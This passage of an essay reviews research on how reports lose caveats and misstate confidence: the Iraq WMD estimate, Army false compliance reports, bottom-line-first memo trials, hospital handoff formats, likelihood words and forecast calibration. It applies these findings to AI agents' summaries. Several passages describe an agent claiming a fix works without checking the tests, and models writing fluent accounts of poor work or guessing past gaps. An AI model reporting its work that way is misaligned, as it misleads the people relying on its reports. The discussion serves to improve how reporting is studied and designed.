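More information was lost from the dissents than from the hedges. "Some believe" doesn't show that the doubters about the tubes included the Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked. The classified wording, "most agencies", already made the majority look stronger than it was, because it counted two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh all the evidence. The four agencies that did weigh it were split evenly. Air Force intelligence, whose dissent was left out, had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones.

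The officials involved gave ordinary reasons for these cuts. One had told the drafter to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether the paper would name an author. He called this a point of style, and thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. The drafters left out the agencies' names because they customarily didn't reveal disagreements in public papers, in case a foreign government learned which cover story was believable. But avoiding "we" didn't require removing the doubt, since a 1998 white paper on Iraq used the word only once and still had many phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "Iraq could".

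Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence similarly criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq for not conveying clearly enough the classified assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was.

The Robb-Silberman commission found that the loss of caveats was most acute in the President's daily briefs. The articles were short, with little room to express doubt, and the headlines had no room for it. Frequent articles on one topic also looked like mounting confirmation, even when they all came from the same source, and that source could be unreliable. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Losing caveats is a real drawback of putting the conclusion first in very few words, although the daily brief was fast to read and clear, as BLUF reports are meant to be. Hedges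 can disappear in the same way when one agent condenses another's findings for the final report.

### Would better rules have prevented it?

The inquiries show in unusual detail how reports lost their caveats, because investigators could trace particular sentences from raw reports to public claims. Like any inquiry into a disaster, they do not show how often the same habits do no harm.

Rules on wording probably would not have changed the agencies' conclusion either. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks, when such work normally takes months, and many analysts told the committee that the rush had hurt its quality. Several would have preferred "We judge that Baghdad has chemical weapons". But many also said their main judgments would have been the same, and the committee agreed that haste did not cause the fundamental flaws. Restoring every caveat would have made the estimate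 more honest, but the view it presented would still have been mistaken. The caveats might still have mattered, because a reader who sees how little evidence there is can ask for more.

Political pressure is another possible explanation for the lost caveats, though both inquiries found no evidence that it had changed the analysis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, includes an earlier Carnegie finding that the change between previous assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. If analysts did lean towards what policymakers wanted, a stricter format would have addressed the lost caveats but not their cause.

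Directive 203 now covers most of these faults, though compliance is less certain. It requires analysts to describe sources, separate assumptions from information, consider alternatives, report disagreement between agencies and explain changes from earlier judgments. In a paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University observed that most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. If so, analysts may be supplying a confidence level because the format requires one.

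### Requirements met on paper

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study of the US Army, gives a much fuller account of what happens when people have to report more than they can do. It starts with the Army's mandatory training. A 2002 study had counted 297 days of required training for company commanders who had only 256 days available. In 2012, the Army's Inspector General visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete every mandatory task while preparing to deploy. Yet units rarely had the option of reporting that they had not complied. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers, concluded that officers routinely certified things that had not happened.

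The false reports included certificates and status reports. One captain described squads of nine in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that every member had proof of completion. Another captain's unit reported for months that 90% of its vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. Officers also invented dates for counselling sessions with their subordinates and made sure none fell on a weekend.

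One colonel said that his brigade commander had to submit a situation report every Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that had not happened yet. Nobody had set out to deceive, and a check that every line was complete would have found nothing wrong.

Heavy reporting duties could also reduce what headquarters learned. In Iraq and Afghanistan, units had to prepare a set of slides, called a storyboard, after every contact with the enemy. One senior officer said some units did not report contacts, to avoid the work. A captain admitted that after a couple of months he copied old storyboards whenever a new incident was roughly similar, and that headquarters no longer got a true picture.

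The people who received the reports often knew they were inaccurate. "Everyone does the best they can, but we know the data is wrong," said an officer on the Army staff at the Pentagon. This distrust limits the damage from any one false figure, but it also makes the true figures useless, because readers can't tell an accurate 100% from an invented one.

Wong and Gerras explain the habit partly by "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a session that never took place, but after hundreds of signatures it feels like paperwork. Ticking a box is also easier than lying to a commander's face. These explanations depend on human psychology and may not apply to an agent. Wong and Gerras also point to demands that the writer cannot meet and forms on which "not done" is unacceptable, which could affect any writer.

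Wong and Gerras based their findings on discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians at four Army posts and the Pentagon. They did not draw a random sample or count how many people admitted to false reports, so their "routinely" is an impression, not a measured rate. Many officers at first denied ever misreporting anything, and admissions usually began about 20 minutes into the conversation. The officers may have needed time to be candid, or the questions may have steered them. But their stories are specific, and the staff who received the reports described the same problem, so it is hard to attribute all the admissions to leading questions. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, Wong and Gerras allow that the practice may be as old as the Army and common to most large bureaucracies, but they studied only the military.

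*Lying to Ourselves* recommends that the Army impose fewer requirements and that leaders accept reports of 85% compliance in some areas. It did not test either change. The second is easier to make, and it would at least give an officer who had trained 85% of his soldiers a reason to report 85%.

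## Trials of fixed formats and assumption checks

Most trials of these conventions test several changes together. For example, researchers change a memo's order, wording and layout, or a hospital adopts a reporting form along with a training programme. Such a trial can show that the changes helped as a whole, but not which of them made the difference.

### Memos in two styles

In the best-known trial behind BLUF, Suchan and Colucci gave US Navy officers in 1989 a memo written in either a "high-impact" or a "bureaucratic" style. Officers who got the high-impact version read it in 17% to 23% less time, understood more and felt less need to reread it.

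The two styles differ in much more than where the main point goes. *Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers* (Booher and Waisanen, 2008) lists the features that researchers used to define the styles.

| Feature | Bureaucratic style | High-impact style |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | In the middle or the last paragraph | In the first paragraph |
| Preview | None | A "contract sentence" after the bottom line, which names the points to come and their order |
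| Sentences | Long, often with passive verbs | Short, with active verbs |
| Words | Abstract | Concrete |
| Layout | Long paragraphs, few headings or lists | Short paragraphs, headings and lists |
| Pronouns | No personal pronouns | First and second person |

The officers might have read just as quickly if the writer had kept the conclusion at the end and changed everything else.

Rogers and Brown (1993) tested whether readers acted on a message, rather than how fast they read it. They sent Army officers written instructions to pick up some additional materials, and more officers complied when the instructions were in the high-impact style. The task did not require officers to judge whether the message was correct. Booher and Waisanen conclude from the two trials that the style is more efficient and more effective, but they were naval officers writing a graduate project that Suchan himself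 supervised, so their summary is not an independent review.

A later trial did test judgment. In *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making*, Suchan (1998) had readers in a medium-sized federal agency evaluate reports in either the high-impact style or the agency's usual bureaucratic one. Readers of the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions. Interviews and other qualitative data suggested that this was because the staff found the new reports abnormal, which distracted them from the content.

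If unfamiliarity was the problem, the benefit might have appeared after a few months of use. But the style may instead save time without improving decisions, and the trial can't separate these explanations. The result is more credible because it came from a researcher who had helped make the case for the style.

Some experiments test order separately from style. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990), in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs, or 'Consider a Particle p....'*, studied science texts, which often derive a principle before they state it. In three experiments with 70 undergraduates, the proof-first order was harder to follow than the principle-first order and left students with a less complete understanding. Plain wording alone seems to matter less. In five other experiments, simplifying the words and sentences of test passages by the equivalent of six school grades had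 no practical effect on comprehension, with one exception.

There is reasonable evidence that stating the main point first helps people understand a text. But the students reading a physics textbook only had to learn a true principle, while someone reading an agent's summary has to decide whether to believe it.

#### Readers who judge other people's investigations

Security adjudicators do a similar job. They decide whether someone should have a security clearance, using reports by investigators whose interviews they did not attend. In *Investigative Report Writing*, Suchan (1989) examined about 120 of these reports, interviewed 12 adjudicators, and watched six of them at work.

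Several wanted a summary of the case at the beginning. More than half said that without a preview they struggled to remember important information, so they took notes or reread the account. All of them thought that reports organised by topic would be easier to use than reports that followed the order of the interview, partly because each topic had its own timeline and the dates became hard to keep apart. A trace is also in chronological order, so a summary that retells a run step by step would have the same drawback.

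The adjudicators skimmed standard paragraphs because they took the familiar wording as a sign that nothing was wrong. Skimming is efficient, but adjudicators can miss a problem if an investigator reports it in a standard paragraph.

They were also suspicious of bad writing. One questioned an investigator's information because of grammar mistakes, and others agreed that such mistakes made them doubt the investigator's thoroughness. Bad writing was never a reliable sign of poor work, and it is almost useless as a sign with AI agents, because a model can write fluent prose about work it did badly.

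These are preferences rather than results, and the interviews also had problems. One group of six expressed few complaints with its chief in the room, but several members were more critical when Suchan spoke to them alone. He recommended testing whether better reports improved adjudicators' speed, comprehension and decisions. He also pointed out that Fielden and Dulek, two prominent advocates of putting the bottom line first, had done no empirical research. They relied on internal IBM studies and executives' anecdotes.

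### When readers see the conclusion first

Suchan and Colucci thought an opening conclusion worked by giving readers a mental model that limits how they interpret the rest. Booher and Waisanen report that the pair considered this helpful because it left readers fewer inferences to make. But if the conclusion is wrong, readers may need to make those inferences. The adjudicators, by contrast, said that knowing what was coming would help them assess it more critically.

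An experiment with an AI tool gives some support to the worry. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays. The radiologists either saw the AI's findings from the start or recorded a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

Seeing the conclusion first therefore made people more inclined to accept it, whether or not they should have. Recording an answer first took no extra time overall, but the radiologists who did so were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they were more attached to their own view.

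The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading order, because writing down an answer commits people in a way that just looking at the X-ray would not. The radiologists could also read the evidence unaided, whereas someone who delegated three hours of programming usually can't judge the result before reading some account of it. Presenting the evidence first may therefore not be realistic. Putting the conclusion's main weakness next to the conclusion is a more practical safeguard, although this experiment did not test it.

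### When a model writes the conclusion first

A human writer can finish the analysis, work out the conclusion and then type it at the top. Most language models produce text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a text of *L* tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*_L) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*_L | *x*₁, …, *x*_(L−1))

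If a model writes its answer first, the answer depends on the prompt but not on the reasoning printed below it. The model may then justify whatever answer it wrote.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much accuracy models lose on mathematics problems when they must give the answer before the reasoning rather than after it. They ran the test partly because business writing often demands conclusions before arguments. Qwen2.5-7B, a small left-to-right model, solved only about 23% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer first.

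They report a 67% loss, though they describe it as a relative drop in one place and as a gap in accuracy in another. The loss is very large on either reading, but the model's score when it reasoned first would be about 70% if the figure is a relative drop and about 90% if it is a gap in percentage points.

LLaDA, a diffusion model similar in size to Qwen, scored about 55% on the same problems whether the answer or the reasoning came first. That is much better than Qwen's score when the answer comes first, but worse when the reasoning comes first. A diffusion model starts with a blank for every token and guesses them all at once, rather than writing from left to right. It keeps the guesses it is most confident in and tries the others again, so it can settle the reasoning before the answer even if the answer appears first on the page.

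In a second test, LLaDA settled on its answer after about 10 of 256 steps when the problem required only adding three numbers, and after about 203 steps when the formula had nested operations. Yu and colleagues then forced the same model to fill in its blanks from left to right, and it settled on an answer by about step 13 even for the hardest formulas. Settling later did not guarantee a correct answer, since the model got only one of the hardest problems right in their analysis of correct and incorrect answers.

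*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that diffusion models can also make their final answer permanent while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still unsettled. The study gave the answer its own slot and delayed when the model could fill it. Accuracy was higher on all three models tested than when part of the reasoning was delayed by a matching amount. The slot itself encouraged the models to answer earlier, so the gain may be specific to that layout. But this is the closest thing to a direct trial of writing the conclusion last, because the study could delay the answer without moving it on the page.

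#### One question about a car wash

A weaker but more familiar case comes from a product that coaches people for job interviews. Its developer tested it by asking whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten lines of instructions that told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then put the same framework inside a product's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines and told the model to lead with specifics. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

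Jo blames the failures on putting the answer before the reasoning. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then contradicted itself by correctly explaining that the car needed to be at the car wash. But this was not typical of the failures. In the 20 responses with the first profile, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there. The early answer may have biased the reasoning that followed, or the long instructions may have kept the model from reasoning properly at all. The two prompts differed in too many ways to tell, and one trick question can't represent ordinary work.

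#### Cases where order mattered little

Whether models answered or explained first made little difference in some tests with images. In *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025), researchers asked models to compare drawings of networks. One model, Qwen2.5, was slightly more accurate when it answered before explaining. The researchers think reasoning first didn't help because their models already reason implicitly before answering. Another possible reason is that judging which of two drawings fits a description doesn't require many written steps.

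*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) found that only larger models could reliably give their reasons before their answers. Answer-first output had fewer formatting errors, which matters if a program has to read the summary.

The large losses in these trials probably overstate the risk for a current agent. When an agent summarizes a run, the commands it ran and their results are already in its context, whereas Qwen had to begin its answer with only the mathematics problem to work from. Many current models also reason at length before they write anything the user sees. Jo's settings switched that feature off, and Yu and colleagues used a small model that lacks it.

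Some risk remains because an agent can have the records without having assessed them. In the earlier payment page example, the agent may have seen the test command return 0 without checking whether the tests ran the faulty code. If it starts its summary with "The payment page is fixed", it commits to that conclusion before considering whether the tests support it.

#### Draft last, display first

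The simplest remedy is to have the agent write the supporting findings first and the conclusion last, then have the software move the conclusion to the top. This lets the model reason before it concludes while still giving the reader the bottom line up front (BLUF).

Miranda (2026), in *Two TLDRs Are Better Than One*, describes a variant for people who run several coding agents at once. He had asked each agent to end with a one-line summary, but a collapsed view in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, hid the end of the response. He now asks for one summary at the start and another at the end. The first is a quick preview. The second is authoritative, and the agent must write it from the finished response, ignoring the preview. He labels the two differently because, in his experience, the model otherwise nearly always copies the first.

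Miranda offers no test data for his method. A reader who sees only the collapsed view sees the preview, which is the less reliable of the two summaries. Moving the final summary to the top would fix this. Readers would also no longer need to notice when the two disagree, although a disagreement might be a useful warning that the agent changed course partway through.

### Handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have tested fixed formats more thoroughly than armies have. SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is a format for urgent messages that people usually trace to US Navy submarines. A nurse using it might phone a doctor to say that a patient's blood pressure has dropped, he had surgery this morning, she thinks he is bleeding, and the doctor should come now. The format separates what she has seen from what she thinks it means. It also gives her a set place to tell a more senior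 colleague what to do, which she might otherwise hesitate to do.

Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the Communication and Patient Hand-Off Tool SBAR on Patient Safety*, reviewed 11 studies. Eight of these compared results before and after a hospital introduced SBAR, and only three were controlled trials. Between them, the studies measured 26 patient outcomes:

- Eight improved significantly.
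- Eleven improved, but the researchers reported no statistical test.
- Six did not change significantly.
- One got worse.

Müller and colleagues call this moderate evidence that SBAR makes patients safer, especially in telephone calls, and say that high-quality research is lacking. "Moderate" seems generous, because the largest group of outcomes had no statistical tests and because hospitals that introduce SBAR are usually trying to improve safety in other ways too.

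#### I-PASS

The strongest single study of a fixed format is Starmer and colleagues' *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014. It concerned the end of a shift, when one junior doctor hands patients over to another. The format, called I-PASS, has five parts:

1. **Illness severity.** The outgoing doctor says how sick the patient is, for example "stable" or "watcher".
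2. **Patient summary.** The doctor describes why the patient is in hospital, what has happened and the plan.
3. **Action list.** The doctor lists what the next shift has to do.
4. **Situation awareness and contingency planning.** The doctor says what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
5. **Synthesis by receiver.** The incoming doctor restates the main points, asks questions and confirms the tasks.

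The first part is a bottom line in a word or two. The fourth resembles ODNI's requirement to explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong.

Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada took part. Researchers examined 10,740 admissions across two six-month periods, one before the programme and one after it.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
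| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |

Unpreventable harm did not change significantly, as we would expect if better communication caused the improvement. A general change in how sick the patients were would probably have affected both preventable and unpreventable harm. Handoffs did not take significantly longer either, which answers a common objection to fixed formats.

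All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so the study had no comparison group over the same period, and other safety efforts could have contributed to the fall in errors. The fall was significant at only six of the nine hospitals. Besides the list of five headings, the programme included a workshop and simulation practice for doctors, feedback from senior staff who observed their handoffs, and a campaign to change the hospitals' culture. The 23% reduction in errors is therefore evidence for the whole programme and can't be credited to the headings alone.

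The fifth part, in which the incoming doctor restates the case in her own words, has no equivalent in an ordinary written report. Restating the case may reveal a misunderstanding while the person who can correct it is still in the room, whereas a radio operator's matching read-back shows only that the words arrived correctly. Restating also makes the doctor think about the case, so she may notice that something is missing. The study did not measure how much of the improvement came from this step.

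### Structured techniques for analysts

No published controlled trial appears to have tested the key-assumptions check on its own. The nearest evidence concerns another technique from the CIA manual, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the strongest, which should discourage just collecting support for a favourite.

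*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. One group received training in the technique and used it on a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The other group worked however they liked. The evidence on whether the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The trained analysts didn't follow all of its steps, so the experiment tested the technique as people use it, which may differ from how the manual describes it.

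A companion paper by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), reports that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Adjusting the analysts' estimates afterwards did improve accuracy. If an analyst gave two competing explanations a 70% and a 50% chance, for example, the researchers could adjust the numbers so that they no longer added up to more than 100%. Making these adjustments and then averaging the estimates across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

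Two further experiments were no more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) tested a version of the technique that the British government taught its analysts and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Participants who used the technique judged probabilities no more coherently than those who used no technique.

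Defenders of structured techniques reply that such experiments leave out most of what the techniques are for. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson emphasise that the techniques put an analyst's thinking on paper, where colleagues can see and challenge it. Participants in most of these trials worked alone, on evidence and explanations that the researchers had chosen. A team that has to come up with its own explanations might benefit from a grid even if a person working alone does not.

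This criticism of the trials is fair, but it isn't evidence that the techniques work in teams. Advocates also recommend the techniques for reducing individual bias, and the experiments tested that claim directly.

In 2016 RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce. The report found that the agencies had made little effort to evaluate the techniques. Its own pilot review of intelligence publications found that those using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This counts in the techniques' favour, although analysts may have chosen them for topics that already called for broad treatment. Considering more outcomes also doesn't make an analyst more accurate about which one will happen.

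The key-assumptions check could do better than the grid because analysts only have to list premises and ask why each must be true, without weighing evidence or estimating probabilities. Researchers could test the check by planting a false premise in the material and counting how many analysts find it with and without the check.

### Whether agents notice what they were not told

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) ran something like that trial on AI models. They built *QuestBench* from problems that each lack exactly one piece of information, and asked models to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some models could solve the complete version of a problem but could not identify what was missing from the incomplete one. Solving a problem and finding the gap in it seem to be partly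 separate skills, so an agent that does the work well may still fail to list the right assumptions.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested coding agents on real software bug reports from which details had been removed. The agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, but they rarely did so unless their instructions encouraged it. They also had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones. When they did ask questions, their results improved considerably.

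More reasoning does not necessarily solve this. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains questions that a model should decline to answer, such as ones that are underspecified or rest on a false premise. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse on average at declining. This may be because such training rewards reaching an answer, and a model that fills a gap with a guess is more likely to reach one.

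The models in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tests also measured whether a model asked a question or declined to answer, which is not quite the same as disclosing an assumption. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old customer records, and the agent decides that "old" means more than two years. It could ask before deleting anything, or it could delete the records and state the assumption in its summary. Stating it afterward is often reasonable when the user is away and the action is easy to reverse. But an agent that never noticed that "old" was ambiguous can do neither, and the assumptions field in its summary would probably stay empty.

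## Experiments on likelihood words and confidence levels

A statement of likelihood can mislead because the reader misunderstands it or because the estimate is wrong. An agent might write that a fix will "probably" hold, meaning a 60% chance, while the user takes it to mean 90%. Or the user might correctly understand it as 60%, when such fixes hold only a third of the time. Better wording can prevent only the first problem.

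### What readers take the words to mean

Concern about likelihood words goes back to March 1951, when American intelligence analysts wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

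Kent then asked the other board members, who had worked on the text together and approved the wording, what probability they took the phrase to mean. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Kent's story involves one phrase and a handful of people, and he told it because the phrase had caused trouble. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gives a more balanced picture, with general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. The risk of misunderstanding therefore depends on which words a writer chooses.

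A poorly chosen likelihood phrase can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

#### Kent's table

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give likelihood words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five terms.

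| Term | Central probability | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

ODNI's current scale has different boundaries from Kent's. An analyst who thinks an event is 85% likely would call it "probable" under Kent's table but "highly probable" under ODNI's. Readers therefore need to know which table the analyst used, but Kent gave up trying to get his printed in the back of every estimate.

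Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his definitions of likelihood words gave language a false precision. He rejected most of their case but conceded that many readers are poets too. Even if a writer chooses "probable" carefully, such a reader may take in only the general mood of the sentence.

Even readers who know the table can get the wrong impression. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance "improbable" makes the event sound more remote than the writer intends. ODNI's definition of "unlikely" also includes 30%. If an agent says a database migration is "unlikely" to lose records, the user may skip a backup that they would probably make if told the chance was about 30%.

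Using two hedges together causes a different problem. In Kent's scheme, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%. A reader who applied both would take "we believe it is likely" to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend this. They usually add "we believe" out of modesty, and Kent thought readers should ignore it and go by "likely".

Specialists also disagreed about "possible". Kent wanted to reserve it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Photo interpreters used it when one explanation of an image was more likely than the others, which Kent would have called "probable". In the letter-and-number code for grading sources, "possibly true" sits in the middle of the scale, although in conversation "possible" often means the chance is low.

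Percentages would avoid most of these misunderstandings. Critics object that precise numbers could bias analysts or the people they advise, but Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observed in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers had rarely tested this claim rigorously. A percentage can look more exact than its basis justifies, which is a reason to explain that basis, as confidence levels are supposed to do.

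### What a confidence level adds

"Low confidence" could mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three:

- **Reliability of the evidence.** How far does the estimate depend on evidence about this case, and how far on what the analyst already believed?
- **Range of reasonable opinion.** How much could sensible people disagree about the right probability?
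- **Responsiveness to new information.** How much would the estimate be likely to change if the analyst kept investigating, given the time and resources available?

The strength of the evidence, the range of opinion and the value of waiting for more information can favour different decisions. In autumn 2010, US intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to get it. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team still put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. The evidence was circumstantial and opinion was divided, but waiting was unlikely to settle the question and gave the people in the compound more time to leave. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would have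 hidden this last factor, the only one of the three that favoured acting.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers can use these distinctions. In August 2016, they gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. Each scenario included a probability and a sentence on each of the three kinds of confidence, and the researchers randomly varied all four. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. They had either little reliable evidence or a large amount, and their disagreement was either minimal or significant. They also said whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

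Each of the three kinds of confidence separately affected how the officials evaluated the decisions. In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could consistently tell the three apart in their own political forecasts. They had no special expertise, so the distinctions don't seem to require years of training.

The scenarios were short and hypothetical, and real decisions involve many more pressures. The officials also read full phrases about the evidence, never the label "low confidence" by itself. The result is a good argument for explaining the basis of an estimate, but it doesn't show that readers understand the usual labels.

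#### Why the labels often fail

National Intelligence University researchers concluded in a paper that ODNI released in 2024 that the intelligence agencies generally had not used confidence levels as intended. Their analysis was based on information up to April 2019.

Because the directive did not define the levels, agencies applied different criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how difficult the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving the agency.

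Some of the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. A reliable source can make an event seem more probable and the analyst more confident, so it is hard to say what the confidence rating adds. In 2013, a senior intelligence official issued guidance on the difference between the two after policymakers complained. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence included the guidance in its 2015 directive, but agencies were still issuing new explanations in December 2018.

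The researchers give "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical combination. But according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush in almost exactly those terms in 2007. Hayden said that a reactor in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could offer this only with low confidence because the agency could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, partly because low confidence made a strike hard to justify. Without Hayden's explanation, a reader could easily have taken the combination of labels for a mistake.

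The university researchers considered clarifying the guidance on confidence levels, making the levels more rigorous, replacing them, or leaving them unchanged. They did not choose among these options, and they called for more research on whether the levels are useful at all. Their evidence, mainly official guidance and the agencies' internal discussions, clearly shows that analysts were confused, but it doesn't measure how many reports misled readers.

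### How accurate people's estimates are

A single outcome is weak evidence of an estimate's quality. If an analyst gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the analyst may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many estimates, researchers can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Suppose an analyst makes 20 forecasts. Ten of them give an event a 90% chance, and seven of those events happen. The other ten give an event a 20% chance, and two happen. The analyst is perfectly calibrated at 20% but overconfident by 20 percentage points at 90%. A standard index combines these results:

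Calibration index = (1/*N*) × Σ *N*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

*N* is the total number of forecasts, *N*ₖ is the number that used probability *f*ₖ, and *o*ₖ is the share of those events that happened. A perfect score is zero, and this analyst's index is (10 × 0.2² + 10 × 0²)/20 = 0.02. Its square root is about 0.14, so the typical gap between the forecast probability and the share of events that happened is 14 percentage points, with larger gaps counting for more.

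A useful forecaster needs both good calibration and discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. If 45% of events happen, an analyst who says 45% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell which events to prepare for.

#### Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, put a number next to each likelihood phrase in internal drafts, such as 1 out of 10 beside "very unlikely". Experts from outside the analysts' division then recorded what had happened.

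The analysts were very accurate, with about 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their calibration index was 0.016, meaning that their forecast probabilities typically differed by 12.7 percentage points from how often the events happened. This gap was mostly due to underconfidence, which was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes could therefore improve the forecasts by making them more extreme. Their simplest correction turned 75% into 90% and 90% into certainty, and it cut the typical gap to 4.6 points. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. They also warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasts, because it would make an overconfident agency's forecasts worse.

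The division left the numbers out of the finished reports that policymakers received. The study therefore shows that the analysts' estimates were accurate, but not whether readers understood the words correctly.

The scoring had to leave out many vague forecasts. About 16% of forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" that were too imprecise to convert. A fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, often because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, and found that the results stayed good when they counted the vague forecasts as 50%.

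Tetlock and Mellers argued in a published comment, *Judging political judgment* (2014), that the questions may have been easy. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half scored almost perfectly. Experts rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. The scoring treated all errors alike, although failing to predict a war is usually much worse than predicting one that doesn't happen.

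A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, partly answers the criticism about easy questions. It examined 2,013 analyst forecasts, converting words such as "likely" to numbers. The forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident, and the study found no evidence that they were good mainly because the topics were easy.

Few other agencies could produce such figures. Mandel and Irwin (2021) observed in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so don't know which way their analysts err.

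#### Officials answering quickly

A much larger study had the opposite result. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and estimated the chance that each was true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time.

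Some officials in the study answered with likelihood terms based on official US guidance instead of percentages, but they were also overconfident. Statements that they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. A standard vocabulary may still help readers understand an estimate.

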